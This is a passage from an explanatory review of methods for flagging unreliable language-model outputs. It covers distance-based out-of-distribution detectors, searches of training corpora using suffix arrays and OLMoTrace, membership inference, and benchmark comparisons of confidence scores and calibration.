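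The distance, by contrast, is nearly useless for picking out the bad summaries of BBC articles, where perplexity works best. Its high score on the pooled summaries also somewhat overstates how well it judges quality. Raters liked the BBC summaries much better than the dialogue summaries (0.70 against 0.38 after rescaling), so a measure can score well on the pool just by distinguishing the sources. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because the distance also ranked summaries within the dialogues.

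Since the two scores fail in different places, the team combined them by adding their percentile ranks. A summary at the 80th percentile for perplexity and the 60th for distance gets 140. The sum had a pooled correlation of 0.415. In selective generation, it gave the best average quality at almost every coverage level, though the gains were modest. For summaries, the area under the curve of quality against share withheld rose from 0.458 with perplexity alone to 0.478 with the sum. For translations, it rose from 0.627 to 0.647.

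The combined score withheld summaries in a sensible order. It withheld summaries of Reddit stories and dialogues first, and almost none of the BBC and CNN summaries until the system was withholding more than 30% of all summaries. Among the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, two of the three with the worst scores read "All images are copyrighted". The third, "It's all change in the world of Poldark", summarized an article about a television drama in which a pregnancy passes in minutes. It is fluent and contains no obvious error, but it tells the reader almost nothing.

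### Larger models with a specialty

Ren and colleagues expected their method to work on decoder-only models, which include most chatbots, but didn't test it on them. *Polysemantic Dropout* (Gupta, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) applies a different method to two medical models built on Llama 2, an open decoder-only model. EYE-LLaMA specialises in eye medicine and MentaLLaMA in mental health. Both make errors outside their specialty, and MentaLLaMA tends to relate any question to mental health.

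The method relies on redundancy. Single neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated concepts (polysemanticity), and the network spreads each concept over many neurons. The team hypothesizes that this redundancy is greater for questions inside the specialty, so the model should be able to lose more neurons before its answer changes.

To test a question, they have the model answer it, and then they identify the 30 neurons in one layer that were most active on the last token. They switch off a few of these at a time, generating the answer again after each step, until GPT-4o judges that its meaning has changed. The dropout tolerance is the fraction of the layer's neurons it takes to change the answer, and the score is 1 minus that.

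A conformal test then turns the score into a decision. It compares the new question with a calibration set of questions from the specialty:

p = (calibration questions with a score at least as high + 1) / (calibration questions + 1)

Suppose there are 99 calibration questions and only three have answers as fragile as the new one. Then p is 4/100, or 0.04. The team repeats this for an early, a middle and a late layer, averages the three p-values and doubles the result. If the layers gave 0.04, 0.02 and 0.03, the final value would be 0.06. A test with a threshold of 0.05 would not flag the question, although it would have flagged it using any one of the layers alone. Because of the doubling, the test flags at most 5% of future in-domain questions however the layers depend on one another, provided those questions come from the same source as the calibration set. There is no guarantee about how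 many outside questions it catches. In practice, false alarms stayed within the limit for EYE-LLaMA but exceeded it for MentaLLaMA at some of the higher thresholds.

The outside questions came from research articles on COVID-19 and from medical entrance exams. The AUROCs were 0.83 and 0.91 for EYE-LLaMA, and 0.95 and 0.96 for MentaLLaMA.

Gupta and colleagues compared the method only with variants of itself, so it is unclear whether it beats relative Mahalanobis distance, which needs no extra answers and no second model. On the COVID questions, the raw score from EYE-LLaMA's early layer had an AUROC of 0.53, while the p-value computed from that score had 0.77. This gap is odd because AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked, and converting them to p-values preserves the ranking, apart from ties. The treatment of questions whose answers never changed may explain the gap.

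The test may also partly detect a question's format. In one analysis of eye-medicine questions, about 41% of those with the most fragile answers were multiple choice, compared with 10% of those with the most robust answers. The entrance exam questions are all multiple choice, and for both models the method did slightly better on them than on the COVID questions.

Allen Schmaltz of the company Reexpress AI builds the distance into the confidence score itself. Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, starts from softmax, the standard formula that turns a network's raw scores *z* into probabilities by computing e^z for each option and dividing by the total. He replaces it with

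probability of option i = (2 + q)^(d × zᵢ) / Σ (2 + q)^(d × z_c)

The similarity, *q*, is the number of training examples in a row, starting from the nearest, that have the same label as the new prediction and were classified correctly. The distance term, *d*, is 1 when the nearest training example is very close and 0 when it is further away than it is for any held-out example. The magnitude, *z*, is the raw score.

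Suppose a film review gets a raw score of 2 for "positive" and 0 for "negative". Softmax gives "positive" a probability of 0.88 whatever the training data look like. The new formula gives it 0.998 with 50 matching neighbours and a *d* of 0.8, but 0.57 with no matching neighbours and a *d* of 0.2. When *d* is 0, both labels always get 0.5.

Schmaltz tested this on two decoder-only models, Phi-3.5-mini and the larger Mixtral 8x7B. He left the models unchanged and trained a small extra network on their hidden states, using 18,000 film reviews. A further rule accepts only predictions from a region where both labels should be right at least 95% of the time. He used short social media posts as the outside text.

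| Model and score | Film reviews: coverage | Accuracy | Social media posts: coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini, softmax | 98% | 93% | 96% | 78% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, new method | 68% | 99% | 1% | 100% |
| Mixtral, softmax | 100% | 93% | 99% | 68% |
| Mixtral, new method | 74% | 99% | 2% | 95% |

In the softmax rows, confidence stops being reliable when the source of the text changes. The new method stays accurate, but only by rejecting 98–99% of the posts. Phi-3.5-mini on its own labelled about three quarters of all the posts correctly, so the new method discards many correct labels. A rival Bayesian method, used with Mixtral, labelled 12% of the posts with 96% accuracy, although only 79% of its "negative" labels were right.

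A harder test used short true-or-false statements. A language model had written the test statements, which look much like the training ones to a human, but earlier classifiers had done worse on them. The new method answered 12% of them with Phi-3.5-mini, all correctly, and none with Mixtral. In this form, the method needs a fixed list of labels and a labelled training set, so it can't score free text.

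### The objection that these detectors measure something else

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that these methods share a flaw that better formulas won't fix. Some detectors measure whether an input's features (the numbers in the network's last layers) are unusual. Others measure whether the network's label prediction is uncertain. Neither measurement gives the probability that the input came from outside the training distribution.

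Most of their experiments use image classifiers. They trained one to classify photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then tested it on photographs of dogs. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the three known classes with an AUROC of only 0.537, because the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats. The training task did not require distinguishing cats from dogs, so the network had not learned features that do so.

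Larger networks have the same problem to a lesser degree. Li and colleagues approximated a best-case detector by training a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and outside images. A real detector couldn't be trained this way because the outside images aren't available in advance. Even with a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier fell more than five points short of a perfect AUROC on the hardest outside set. Using only the most useful features improved detection with Mahalanobis distance by over ten points on average, but with one network, features chosen for one outside set made detection of other sets worse.

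Uncertainty about labels does not reliably identify images from outside the training source. A photograph with several objects in it makes a classifier unsure even if it comes from the training source, and uncertainty separated such photographs from outside images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Images of striped textures belonged to none of the training categories but produced no more uncertainty than ordinary photographs.

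They make a related point about models that estimate how probable an input is. Suppose the training data follow a bell curve centred on 0 and the outside data follow one centred on 2, both with a variance of 1. Flagging low-probability inputs with a perfect model of the training data gives an AUROC of 0.86. A terrible model, centred far to the left, reaches 0.92 because the probability it assigns keeps falling as points move to the right. A detector needs the *ratio* of an input's probability under the outside source to its probability under the training source.

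Relative Mahalanobis distance, as Ren and colleagues use it, comes closer to that than Li and colleagues suggest. They discuss an earlier version that uses only in-distribution data. The version for text also uses the background Gaussian, and half the relative distance equals the logarithm of this ratio plus a constant. In the two-number example, the article from elsewhere is about 3.3 times as likely under the background as under the domain.

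The accuracy of the estimate still depends on the background data. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It recognised bottles and cans as outsiders but had trouble with hamsters and mice. For translation, Ren and colleagues swapped one web corpus for another as the background and got similar results, so the choice may matter less when the background is very broad.

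### Predicting errors instead of origins

There is a practical reply to all of this, which is that a reader doesn't care where a text came from. A flag has to predict errors, and it can do that without identifying the source. The legal translations support this view, and so does another result from Ren and colleagues. They also trained a plain classifier to separate the hidden states of BBC summaries from those of background text. It was better than relative distance at recognising summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles as outsiders, with an AUROC of 0.989. But its pooled correlation with the human ratings was 0.213, well below the 0.385 of relative distance and even below perplexity. The classifier put news from other publishers and casual chat at much the same distance, although the summariser coped with CNN articles almost as well as with the BBC's. (For translation, the two methods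 predicted quality about equally well, and neither did it well.)

The reply also weakens one piece of evidence in the critique. Li and colleagues tested a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. An uncertainty threshold that accepted 95% of familiar examples also accepted more than 95% of examples from a second dataset, SNLI. They count this as a failure, but SNLI poses the same task with different sentences, so many of the model's confident answers may have been right. Li and colleagues themselves think that when the source changes only mildly, users often care more about the model handling the change than reporting it.

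When the goal is to predict errors, however, distance has to be compared with every other score, and inside the training domain it performs much worse than they do. It is useful when inputs come from a mixture of sources and the model is much worse on some of them. Gupta and colleagues' AUROCs don't show whether that holds for the medical models, because they count a flag as correct whenever the question came from outside the training domain, whether or not the answer was wrong.

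### Why a web-scale corpus breaks the test

Relative distance works because the training domain is a small, distinctive part of a much larger background. A general chatbot's training corpus is a broad sample of the web, so a Gaussian fitted to it would nearly coincide with one fitted to general web text, and the relative distance would be close to zero for every text. A single Gaussian would also poorly describe a corpus that includes recipes, court rulings and computer code, and its centre could easily lie where there are no actual texts.

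The conformal test has a similar problem. It needs calibration questions from the same source as future in-domain questions, but it is unclear which questions would fall outside the domain of a general chatbot. A company could calibrate on a sample of last month's questions, but that would define the domain by what users ask and have little to do with the training data.

The experiments on PEGASUS and the medical models avoid the problem by counting only the fine-tuning data as "inside", although the models' earlier general pretraining may well have included CNN articles and medical exam questions. Anyone who uses a general model for one narrow job could do the same by treating a few thousand typical requests as the domain. For an open-ended chatbot, it is more practical to check something smaller, such as how often a particular name, phrase or fact occurs in the training corpus.

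## Searches of the training corpus for generated text

To check whether phrases occur in the training corpus, reading through trillions of tokens for every generated sentence would take far too long. A suffix array avoids this by sorting all the suffixes of the corpus beforehand.

### How to find a phrase among a trillion tokens

Suppose the whole corpus is "the cat sat on the mat". A suffix is everything from one word to the end, so this corpus has six. In alphabetical order, they start at word 2 ("cat sat on the mat"), word 6 ("mat"), word 4 ("on the mat"), word 3 ("sat on the mat"), word 1 ("the cat sat on the mat") and word 5 ("the mat"). The suffix array is this list of starting points: 2, 6, 4, 3, 1, 5. The two occurrences of "the" are side by side in the list, as are all occurrences of any phrase in any corpus.

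To count a phrase, software looks at the middle of the list, checks whether the phrase comes earlier or later in alphabetical order, and repeats this on the remaining half. This search finds the first match, and a second search finds the last. Every entry between them also matches, so the software can calculate the count from the two positions. Each search of a list of 1.3 trillion entries takes about 40 steps.

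Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, built such an index for RedPajama, the 1.3-trillion-token corpus behind the open RedPajama-INCITE models. (They left out its books for copyright reasons.) One of their example questions is "Published on Feb 21, 1848, which two authors were responsible for the Communist Manifesto?" These are the counts for five of its three-token phrases, added up over the ten parts of the corpus:

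| Phrase | Occurrences |
|---|---|
| Published on Feb | 12,812 |
| on Feb 21 | 28,923 |
| 21, 1848 | 4,649 |
| for the Communist | 56,306 |
| Manifesto | 1,616,091 |

"Manifesto" is a three-token phrase by itself because the software splits it into "Man", "if" and "esto".

The simplest score for a question is the average of its counts, but one common phrase can dominate that average. If the question had only these five phrases, "Manifesto" would supply 94% of the total. That count also includes mentions of other manifestos, and the table doesn't show who wrote this one. Zhang and colleagues also counted key phrases that GPT-4o picked out, such as "authors of Communist Manifesto", and computed a second score from how often each token follows the ones before it in the corpus.

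### Whether phrase counts predict wrong answers

The team tested these "lexical coverage" scores on answers from the 3B and 7B versions of RedPajama-INCITE. Two of the three question sets, TriviaQA and NQ-Open, contain open factual questions. In the third, CoQA, the answer is usually a short span copied from a passage. The team counted an answer as wrong unless it exactly matched a reference answer.

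Coverage alone was a weak signal. With the 7B model, the frequency of a question's wording had an AUROC of about 0.6 on the open questions and no measurable relationship with correctness on CoQA. The average log-probability of the answer's tokens was a better signal on all three sets.

The frequency of the answer's wording in the training corpus was harder to interpret. Very frequent answers were often wrong, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to memorised or templated patterns. Below a certain frequency, answers tended to be real names, and the more frequent ones were more likely to be correct. On CoQA, high frequency was a strong sign of a correct answer, but a weaker one when the team marked answers by word overlap with the reference.

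They then trained small classifiers to label answers as right or wrong. Half the answers in each test were wrong, so guessing would get 0.5. These are the accuracies for the 7B model, where the decision trees ask at most three yes-or-no questions in a row:

| Question set | Log-probability, one threshold | Log-probability, tree | Tree with counts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.762 | 0.773 | 0.781 |
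| NQ-Open | 0.642 | 0.588 | 0.727 |
| CoQA | 0.697 | 0.712 | 0.728 |

The gain on TriviaQA is smaller than the variation between runs. The gain on NQ-Open is much larger, but the evidence for it is weak. The tree that used log-probability alone was a poor baseline, since a plain threshold already beat it. The standard deviation across five runs was 0.126 for the threshold and 0.057 for the tree with counts. Nearly all the NQ-Open accuracies are multiples of 1/165, which is what five runs with only 33 test answers each would produce. The tree with counts also used the log-probability of the question, so the counts may not explain the whole gain.

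Some of the benefit came from catching a formatting failure, in which the model sometimes wrote only the label that introduced each question in its prompt instead of an answer. One branch of a tree that used phrase counts isolated 57 wrong outputs, and all the printed examples from that branch show this failure. A one-line filter could catch them without a corpus. When answers were marked by word overlap, adding raw counts lowered accuracy on NQ-Open from 0.602 to 0.551 for the 3B model but raised it for the 7B model.

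### Facts that the corpus rarely mentions

Matching wording is a crude measure of what a model knows. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) uses a more direct measure, the number of documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", the researchers counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence, using software that recognises which person or place a name refers to.

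The number of relevant documents strongly predicted accuracy. On TriviaQA, the open model BLOOM-176B answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

Two further results count against the explanation that questions about rare facts are just harder. People who could read the background text were most accurate on questions about the rarest facts. The team also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, once on a full web corpus and once without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. The second model did much worse on questions that had many relevant documents in the full corpus. The two models differed little on questions about rare facts, because the first was already poor at them.

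A flag can't use this count directly, because it requires knowing the *correct* answer. Counting only the question's subject isn't enough, since where subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the count for either one alone no longer correlated with accuracy. A flag could count documents that contain both the subject and the model's own answer, but a wrong answer may also have a high count. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) examines false answers from OLMo, a family of models whose training data the Allen Institute for AI publishes. It compares how reliably a phrase in the prompt triggers a false answer with how often documents containing that phrase also contain that answer. The paper treats such associations as a way to trace hallucinations to the corpus, so a false answer can appear in many documents alongside the phrase that triggers it.

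The effect of rarity has persisted in newer models. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2 on four-option multiple-choice questions about names that appear in the corpus either very often or exactly once.

| Model size | Accuracy, frequent names | Accuracy, names seen once |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 87% | 54% |
| 13B | 88% | 61% |
| 32B | 92% | 68% |

Larger models narrow the gap but don't close it. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) argue in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* that common evaluations obscure how models behave on rare knowledge, and averaging the two columns would indeed hide most of the gap.

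These numbers also show how well rarity could work as a flag. Suppose half the questions are about frequent names and half are about names seen once, and the flag marks every answer about a name seen once. For the 32B model, it would catch about 80% of the wrong answers but also mark 43% of the correct ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.69. The test uses the two extremes of frequency, so a realistic mixture of names would probably be harder to separate.

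Ye and colleagues also asked about events from after the models' release, which the corpus can't contain. Their main results use only questions the models had failed in an open-ended version, so those questions may not be representative. Without that filter, the 13B model correctly answered 32% of one set and 53% of another, compared with 74% and 80% on material from the corpus.

Ye and colleagues also report that the 32B model is much less accurate at judging its own answers outside the corpus. It correctly judged whether an answer was right 84% of the time on academic questions from the corpus and 55% of the time on one set of recent questions. But 83% of its answers to the academic questions were correct, so approving every answer would have scored almost as well. On the recent questions, rejecting every answer would have scored 56%. The result is therefore weak evidence that the model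 can assess its own answers, even on familiar material, and Ye and colleagues acknowledge that they did not account for the proportion of correct answers in each set.

### How much of a model's text is new

A search for exact wording faces a different problem because most text contains short phrases that appear in the corpus and longer ones that don't. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, measured this for Pythia-12B, an open model trained on a 334-billion-token corpus. They had the model generate 500 documents of 1,000 tokens each without a prompt, and compared these with scientific papers and Reddit posts that people wrote after the corpus was complete.

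| Length of phrase | New in Pythia's text | New in human text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 8% | 5% |
| 10 tokens | 93% | 98% |
| 100 tokens | 99% | 100% |

Pythia's phrases of up to four tokens were new slightly more often than those in human text, and its longer phrases were new less often. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) found the opposite with small models and much smaller corpora. Only 2–3% of those models' two-word phrases were new, compared with 6% in human text, but their phrases longer than six words were new more often than those in human text.

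The share of new text also depends on how the software picks tokens. A setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours the most likely ones. When Merrill and colleagues halved the temperature from its standard value, the share of new ten-token phrases fell from 93% to 71%. Beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and returns the most probable, copied much more. With eight candidates, it produced one document with 408 consecutive tokens from the training data. Larger models also copied more than smaller ones. Much of the copied material was boilerplate, such as a software licence that appears about 45,000 times in the corpus.

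A flag for wording absent from the corpus would mark almost every sentence if it checked ten tokens at a time, and almost none if it checked two. Human questions also contain many absent phrases. Zhang and colleagues found that 44% of the five-token phrases in NQ-Open questions never occur in RedPajama, and one missing phrase from CoQA is the ordinary "asked king to send him". Pythia-12B is an older model and wrote without instructions, so a current chatbot may copy more or less than it did, but it seems unlikely that any phrase length could separate true sentences from false ones.

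### Showing the matches to readers

A system can show matches to the reader instead of turning them into a score. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes such a tool for OLMo's public chat page. The tool searches all 4.6 trillion tokens of training data, including the instruction data, and takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of typical length.

For every position in the answer, the tool finds the longest stretch starting there that occurs word for word in the corpus. The suffix array lets it do this with one search per position. In the six-word corpus above, "the mat was red" does not occur in full, but it would come right after "the mat" in the alphabetical list. The longest match is always with an entry next to that place, so the tool compares only the neighbouring entries and finds a two-word match.

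An answer of 458 tokens has far too many matches to display. The tool keeps about one match for every 20 tokens, choosing those whose words are least likely to appear together by chance. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each match, merges overlapping matches, and highlights them in the answer. The highlight is brighter when the documents are more relevant to the conversation.

In one example, OLMo writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair. The tool highlights the phrase and lists web pages containing it, often with a link to the original page. A reader can then judge whether the page is reliable and whether the words mean the same thing in context. Liu and colleagues warn that a match is not evidence for the answer, and that the document didn't necessarily cause the model to write it. Brightness measures relevance, so a bright highlight could just as well mark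 a popular myth. (The source links in some commercial products work differently, because those systems usually retrieve documents before they write the answer.)

*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) points out that when the display merges overlapping matches, it can highlight a passage that never occurs as a whole in the corpus. For example, if one document contains "the bridge opened in 1932" and a document about a different bridge contains "opened in 1932 by the king", the merged highlight would join them into one claim.

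Exact matching also misses copies with small changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace worked well on seven-token snippets with renamed variables but failed to trace the source of snippets longer than 15 tokens, because each new name breaks the match. The matches that are found may be mostly outside the answer's conclusion. When *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced OLMo's answers to moral questions, 86% of the copied tokens were in the intermediate reasoning and only about 1% in the decision.

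### Four combinations of seen and true

A generated statement can be in the corpus or not, and true or false, and all four combinations occur:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| In the corpus | The Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair | Barack Obama was born in Kenya |
| Not in the corpus | A correct sum with unusual numbers | Friedrich Nietzsche once met James Watt |

*HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) traced the errors of language models back to training data. A corpus can contain false statements, such as conspiracy theories, and also text that was correct where it first appeared but is wrong when a model reuses it. For example, when models write computer code, they sometimes import packages (libraries of ready-made code) that the public index of Python packages doesn't contain. OLMo produced 73 such names, and 28 of them were in its training corpus. Llama-3-70B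 produced 29, and 21 of them were in C4, a public web corpus that the researchers used as a stand-in because Meta hasn't released the model's training data. The researchers read some of the matching documents and found that the names referred to files in someone's own project, packages no longer in use, or parts of other packages. A corpus search would therefore have found these names without revealing that the model had used them incorrectly.

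To test false statements that are not in the corpus, the team asked models to describe famous meetings between people whose lives never overlapped, such as Watt and Nietzsche, who was born 25 years after Watt died. In the invented meetings they checked for three models, the two names rarely appeared in the same document, so a corpus search would work well as a flag for these statements.

Flagging every statement that is not in the training corpus would work badly when new statements are true. Ye and colleagues gave the 32B OLMo 2 model school-level maths problems. It solved 90% of problems from its training data, 88% of comparable problems outside it, and 83% of problems with altered names and numbers. Flagging every new solution would mostly have marked correct ones. The theoretical result linking new output to false output excludes cases of this kind.

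A model can also generate a false claim when its training corpus contains the correct information. Ravichander and colleagues found that Llama models often named the wrong college for a US senator even though C4 contained a Wikipedia article with the right one. Finding that the corpus covers a topic is therefore only weak evidence that a particular claim about it is true. A search that found both the claim and a document contradicting it would be more useful, but someone would still have to decide which document to believe.

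### When the corpus is secret

When a model's training data is undisclosed, researchers can search a public corpus instead. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) does this for 32 models, and cautions that its results are associations and don't measure what any particular model saw. A public corpus is a reasonable substitute for estimating how common a fact is in the training data. Kandpal and colleagues ranked TriviaQA questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five public corpora, and the correlations between the rankings were 0.87 to 0.97. A public corpus is less suitable for checking whether a model saw a particular sentence, because one web crawl may have picked up a sentence that another missed.

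The other option is membership inference, which tries to determine from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) lists it among the main approaches to inferring training data from a finished model. The simplest form of membership inference computes the text's perplexity and guesses that the model has seen the text if the perplexity is low. Since some text is easy to predict even if a model hasn't seen it, a better version compares the result with the perplexity under a second model that hasn't seen the text. With invented numbers, a licence notice might have a perplexity of 1.2 under both models, which is no evidence either way. A diary entry with a perplexity of 6 under the first model and 15 under the second would suggest that the first model had seen it.

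This test is likely to be weak on a large model. A document that appears once among trillions of tokens can have only a small effect on the model, and the model recalls the facts in such documents worst. A document counted as unseen can also contain much text that the model was trained on. Merrill and colleagues found that 25% of the held-out documents for Pythia's corpus shared a run of 50 tokens with the training data.

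Membership inference has a more basic problem with generated text, which tends to have low perplexity whether or not it was in the corpus. Comparing with a second model doesn't remove this bias, because a model usually predicts its own output better than another model does. Membership inference makes more sense for text the model didn't generate, such as a book that an author suspects a developer of using.

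## Benchmark tests of confidence scores read from outputs

A corpus search needs the training data or a close substitute, but most confidence scores need only the model's output text and, in some cases, its token probabilities. Researchers have tested dozens of these scores by checking whether low-confidence answers are wrong more often. The scores fall into four families, and none is best on every task.

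### How the scores work

The least computationally demanding scores need almost no extra computing because they use token probabilities that the model calculates anyway. They include sequence probability, perplexity and mean token entropy, which averages the entropy over all positions. Users can calculate these scores only if the provider releases the probabilities, and many providers release only text.

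The consistency of a model's answers across several samples can be measured from the text alone. The simplest measure, self-consistency, is the share of samples that give the most common answer.

Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024, uses the whole spread of answers. Another language model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, and the score is the entropy over the groups. Suppose ten answers about the capital of Australia have three meanings: six name Canberra, three Sydney and one Melbourne. The semantic entropy is

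−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.90 nats

If all ten answers named Canberra in ten different wordings, they would form one group, so the semantic entropy would be 0. But the entropy over the wordings would be ln 10, or about 2.30 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms).

A related score skips the grouping and averages the similarity of all pairs of answers. If similarity is 1 for the same meaning and 0 otherwise, the answers above have an average similarity of (6² + 3² + 1²) / 10², or 0.46, which gives an uncertainty of 0.54. Real similarity measures also give values between 0 and 1 for answers that partly match.

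These scores typically need five to ten answers per question and a model to compare them. They are also noisy. If a model gives its usual answer 95% of the time, ten samples will all agree in about 60% of runs, so the same question can score zero in one run and nonzero in the next. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for short answers, where random sampling often produces duplicates, and compares the candidates from a beam search instead.

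Verbalised confidence works with any chatbot. The user asks the model to state its confidence as a percentage, either with the answer, which adds a few tokens, or in a follow-up prompt. In a similar method, P(True), the user asks the model whether its own answer is true and uses the probability of the word "True" as the score.

Other scores compare different models. One of these is total uncertainty, the subject of MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* (March 2026). Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, define it as the sum of two parts:

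aleatoric part = 1 − average similarity among the model's own answers

epistemic part = average similarity among its own answers − average similarity to other models' answers

If a model answers "Sydney" every time, the aleatoric part of its uncertainty is 0. If four other models are equally consistent but only one of them also chooses Sydney, the average similarity across models is 0.25, so the epistemic part and the total are both 0.75. Adding the two parts cancels out the model's similarity to itself, so total uncertainty measures only how much the models disagree.

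| Family | Access needed | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Probabilities from the model | Almost none |
| Agreement among samples | Text, though some versions also use probabilities | About five to ten answers, plus comparisons |
| Verbalised confidence | Text (P(True) usually needs probabilities) | A few tokens or one more prompt |
| Disagreement between models | Text from several models | For example, two answers from each of five models, plus comparisons |

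### Calibration before and after reinforcement learning

Expected calibration error, a common measure of calibration, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Suppose a model is 90% confident in 60 answers and gets 80% of them right, and is 60% confident in 40 others and gets 55% right. The gaps are 10 and 5 percentage points, and their average, weighted by the number of answers, is 8 points, or 0.08.

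In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported that large language models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) showed that the pretrained model was well calibrated on a set of exam questions, but that its calibration became much worse after later training, which included reinforcement learning. Nakkiran and colleagues found the same pattern for confidence in meanings.

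Results for later models are mixed. In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda (2026) tested six post-trained models. The table below gives the calibration errors on TriviaQA for five of them. The last column is for the researchers' own method, which splits an answer into claims and scores each one.

| Model | Token probabilities | Verbalised, after a chain of thought | Claim-level method |
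|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.046 | 0.113 | 0.200 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.044 | 0.042 | 0.123 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.310 | 0.164 | 0.126 |
| GPT-4o | 0.090 | 0.310 | 0.006 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 0.047 | 0.087 |

Abbasli and colleagues conclude that verbalised confidence is better calibrated on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 than on the smaller models, and suggest that training for reasoning helps. But GPT-4o has the worst verbalised score in the table. They also write that their method beats the uncalibrated baseline on every model, but it is clearly worse than the baseline on Llama and Mistral.

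The GPT-4o row shows that a low calibration error doesn't make a score good at flagging wrong answers. The claim-level method cut the error from 0.090 to 0.006, but it was worse than token probabilities at telling wrong answers from right ones, with an AUROC of 0.623 compared with 0.765.

A standard remedy for poor calibration is to adjust the scores with a formula fitted to examples whose correct answers are known. One such formula, Platt scaling, reduced Mistral's calibration error on TriviaQA from 0.044 to 0.010 but increased GPT-4o's from 0.090 to 0.232. Such rescaling normally leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged, so even when it improves calibration, it doesn't make the scores better at separating wrong answers from right ones.

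Model size seems to matter for verbalised confidence. On questions with one right answer, Goloburda and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's stated confidence scored 0.855 on their scale from random to perfect, compared with 0.427 for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4.1's confidence ranked its answers very well, but the result comes from 539 short questions. GPT-4.1 came out in 2025, and it is an open question how well calibrated the leading models of late 2026 are.

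### Which score works best depends on the task

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison, covering eleven tasks: four question sets, two translation sets, a summarisation set, and biographies in four languages. For the question, translation and summarisation sets, the team used base versions of Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B. They also tested text-only scores on the question sets with GPT-4o-mini and chat versions of the other two models.

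The benchmark's main measure is the prediction rejection ratio, which Goloburda and colleagues also used. It measures how much the average quality of the released answers improves as the system withholds the least confident ones. If random withholding leaves average quality at 0.60, perfect withholding would raise it to 0.90, and withholding by confidence score raises it to 0.75, the ratio is 0.5. The benchmark calculates the ratio from the areas under whole curves, so it doesn't depend on one threshold. A negative ratio means the confidence score does worse than random withholding.

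These are the ratios for outputs of different lengths, averaged over the question, translation and summarisation tasks and both base models:

| Score | 1–2 characters | 7–24 | 86–138 | 211–1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Average similarity of samples | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | −0.05 | −0.51 | −0.37 | −0.03 |
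| Relative Mahalanobis distance of the output | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.12 | −0.14 |

Sequence probability, which takes the least compute, is the best score in the table for the shortest outputs, where wording and meaning are almost the same. Its performance drops on longer outputs, while that of sample similarity holds up. Some of this pattern may come from the tasks rather than from length, because most outputs of one or two characters are probably answer letters from a multiple-choice test, and the longest probably include many worked maths problems.

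P(True) did badly everywhere. Vashurin and colleagues suggest the models were too small, since Kadavath and colleagues had found that larger models assessed their own answers better. The chat models' verbalised confidence was worse than sampling on two sets of free-text questions (CoQA and TriviaQA) but better on the multiple-choice questions.

The poor results for relative distance are consistent with the BBC experiments, where it was nearly useless for picking out bad summaries within the training domain. Here, too, the test data came from the same datasets as the data used to fit the distance. A score that combined token probabilities with a distance did much better, and was the best score for Stable LM on maths problems.

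Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, tested 46 scores on four kinds of hallucination. The tasks were short factual questions, long factual answers, questions about things that don't exist, and answers that should rely only on a supplied document. The last task, RAGTruth, has human labels that mark a statement as a hallucination if the document doesn't support it, even if the statement is true.

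The scores' ranking on one task barely predicted their ranking on another, with Kendall's τ between tasks averaging only 0.09 to 0.13. Rankings carried over better between models on the same task, with τ ranging from 0.30 for the questions about nonexistent things to 0.71 for the long answers. The scores based on Mahalanobis distance did consistently badly, ranking among the bottom five in 10 of 12 combinations of task and model. Agnimo and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because a hallucination is a sample from the model like any other output and need not look unusual.

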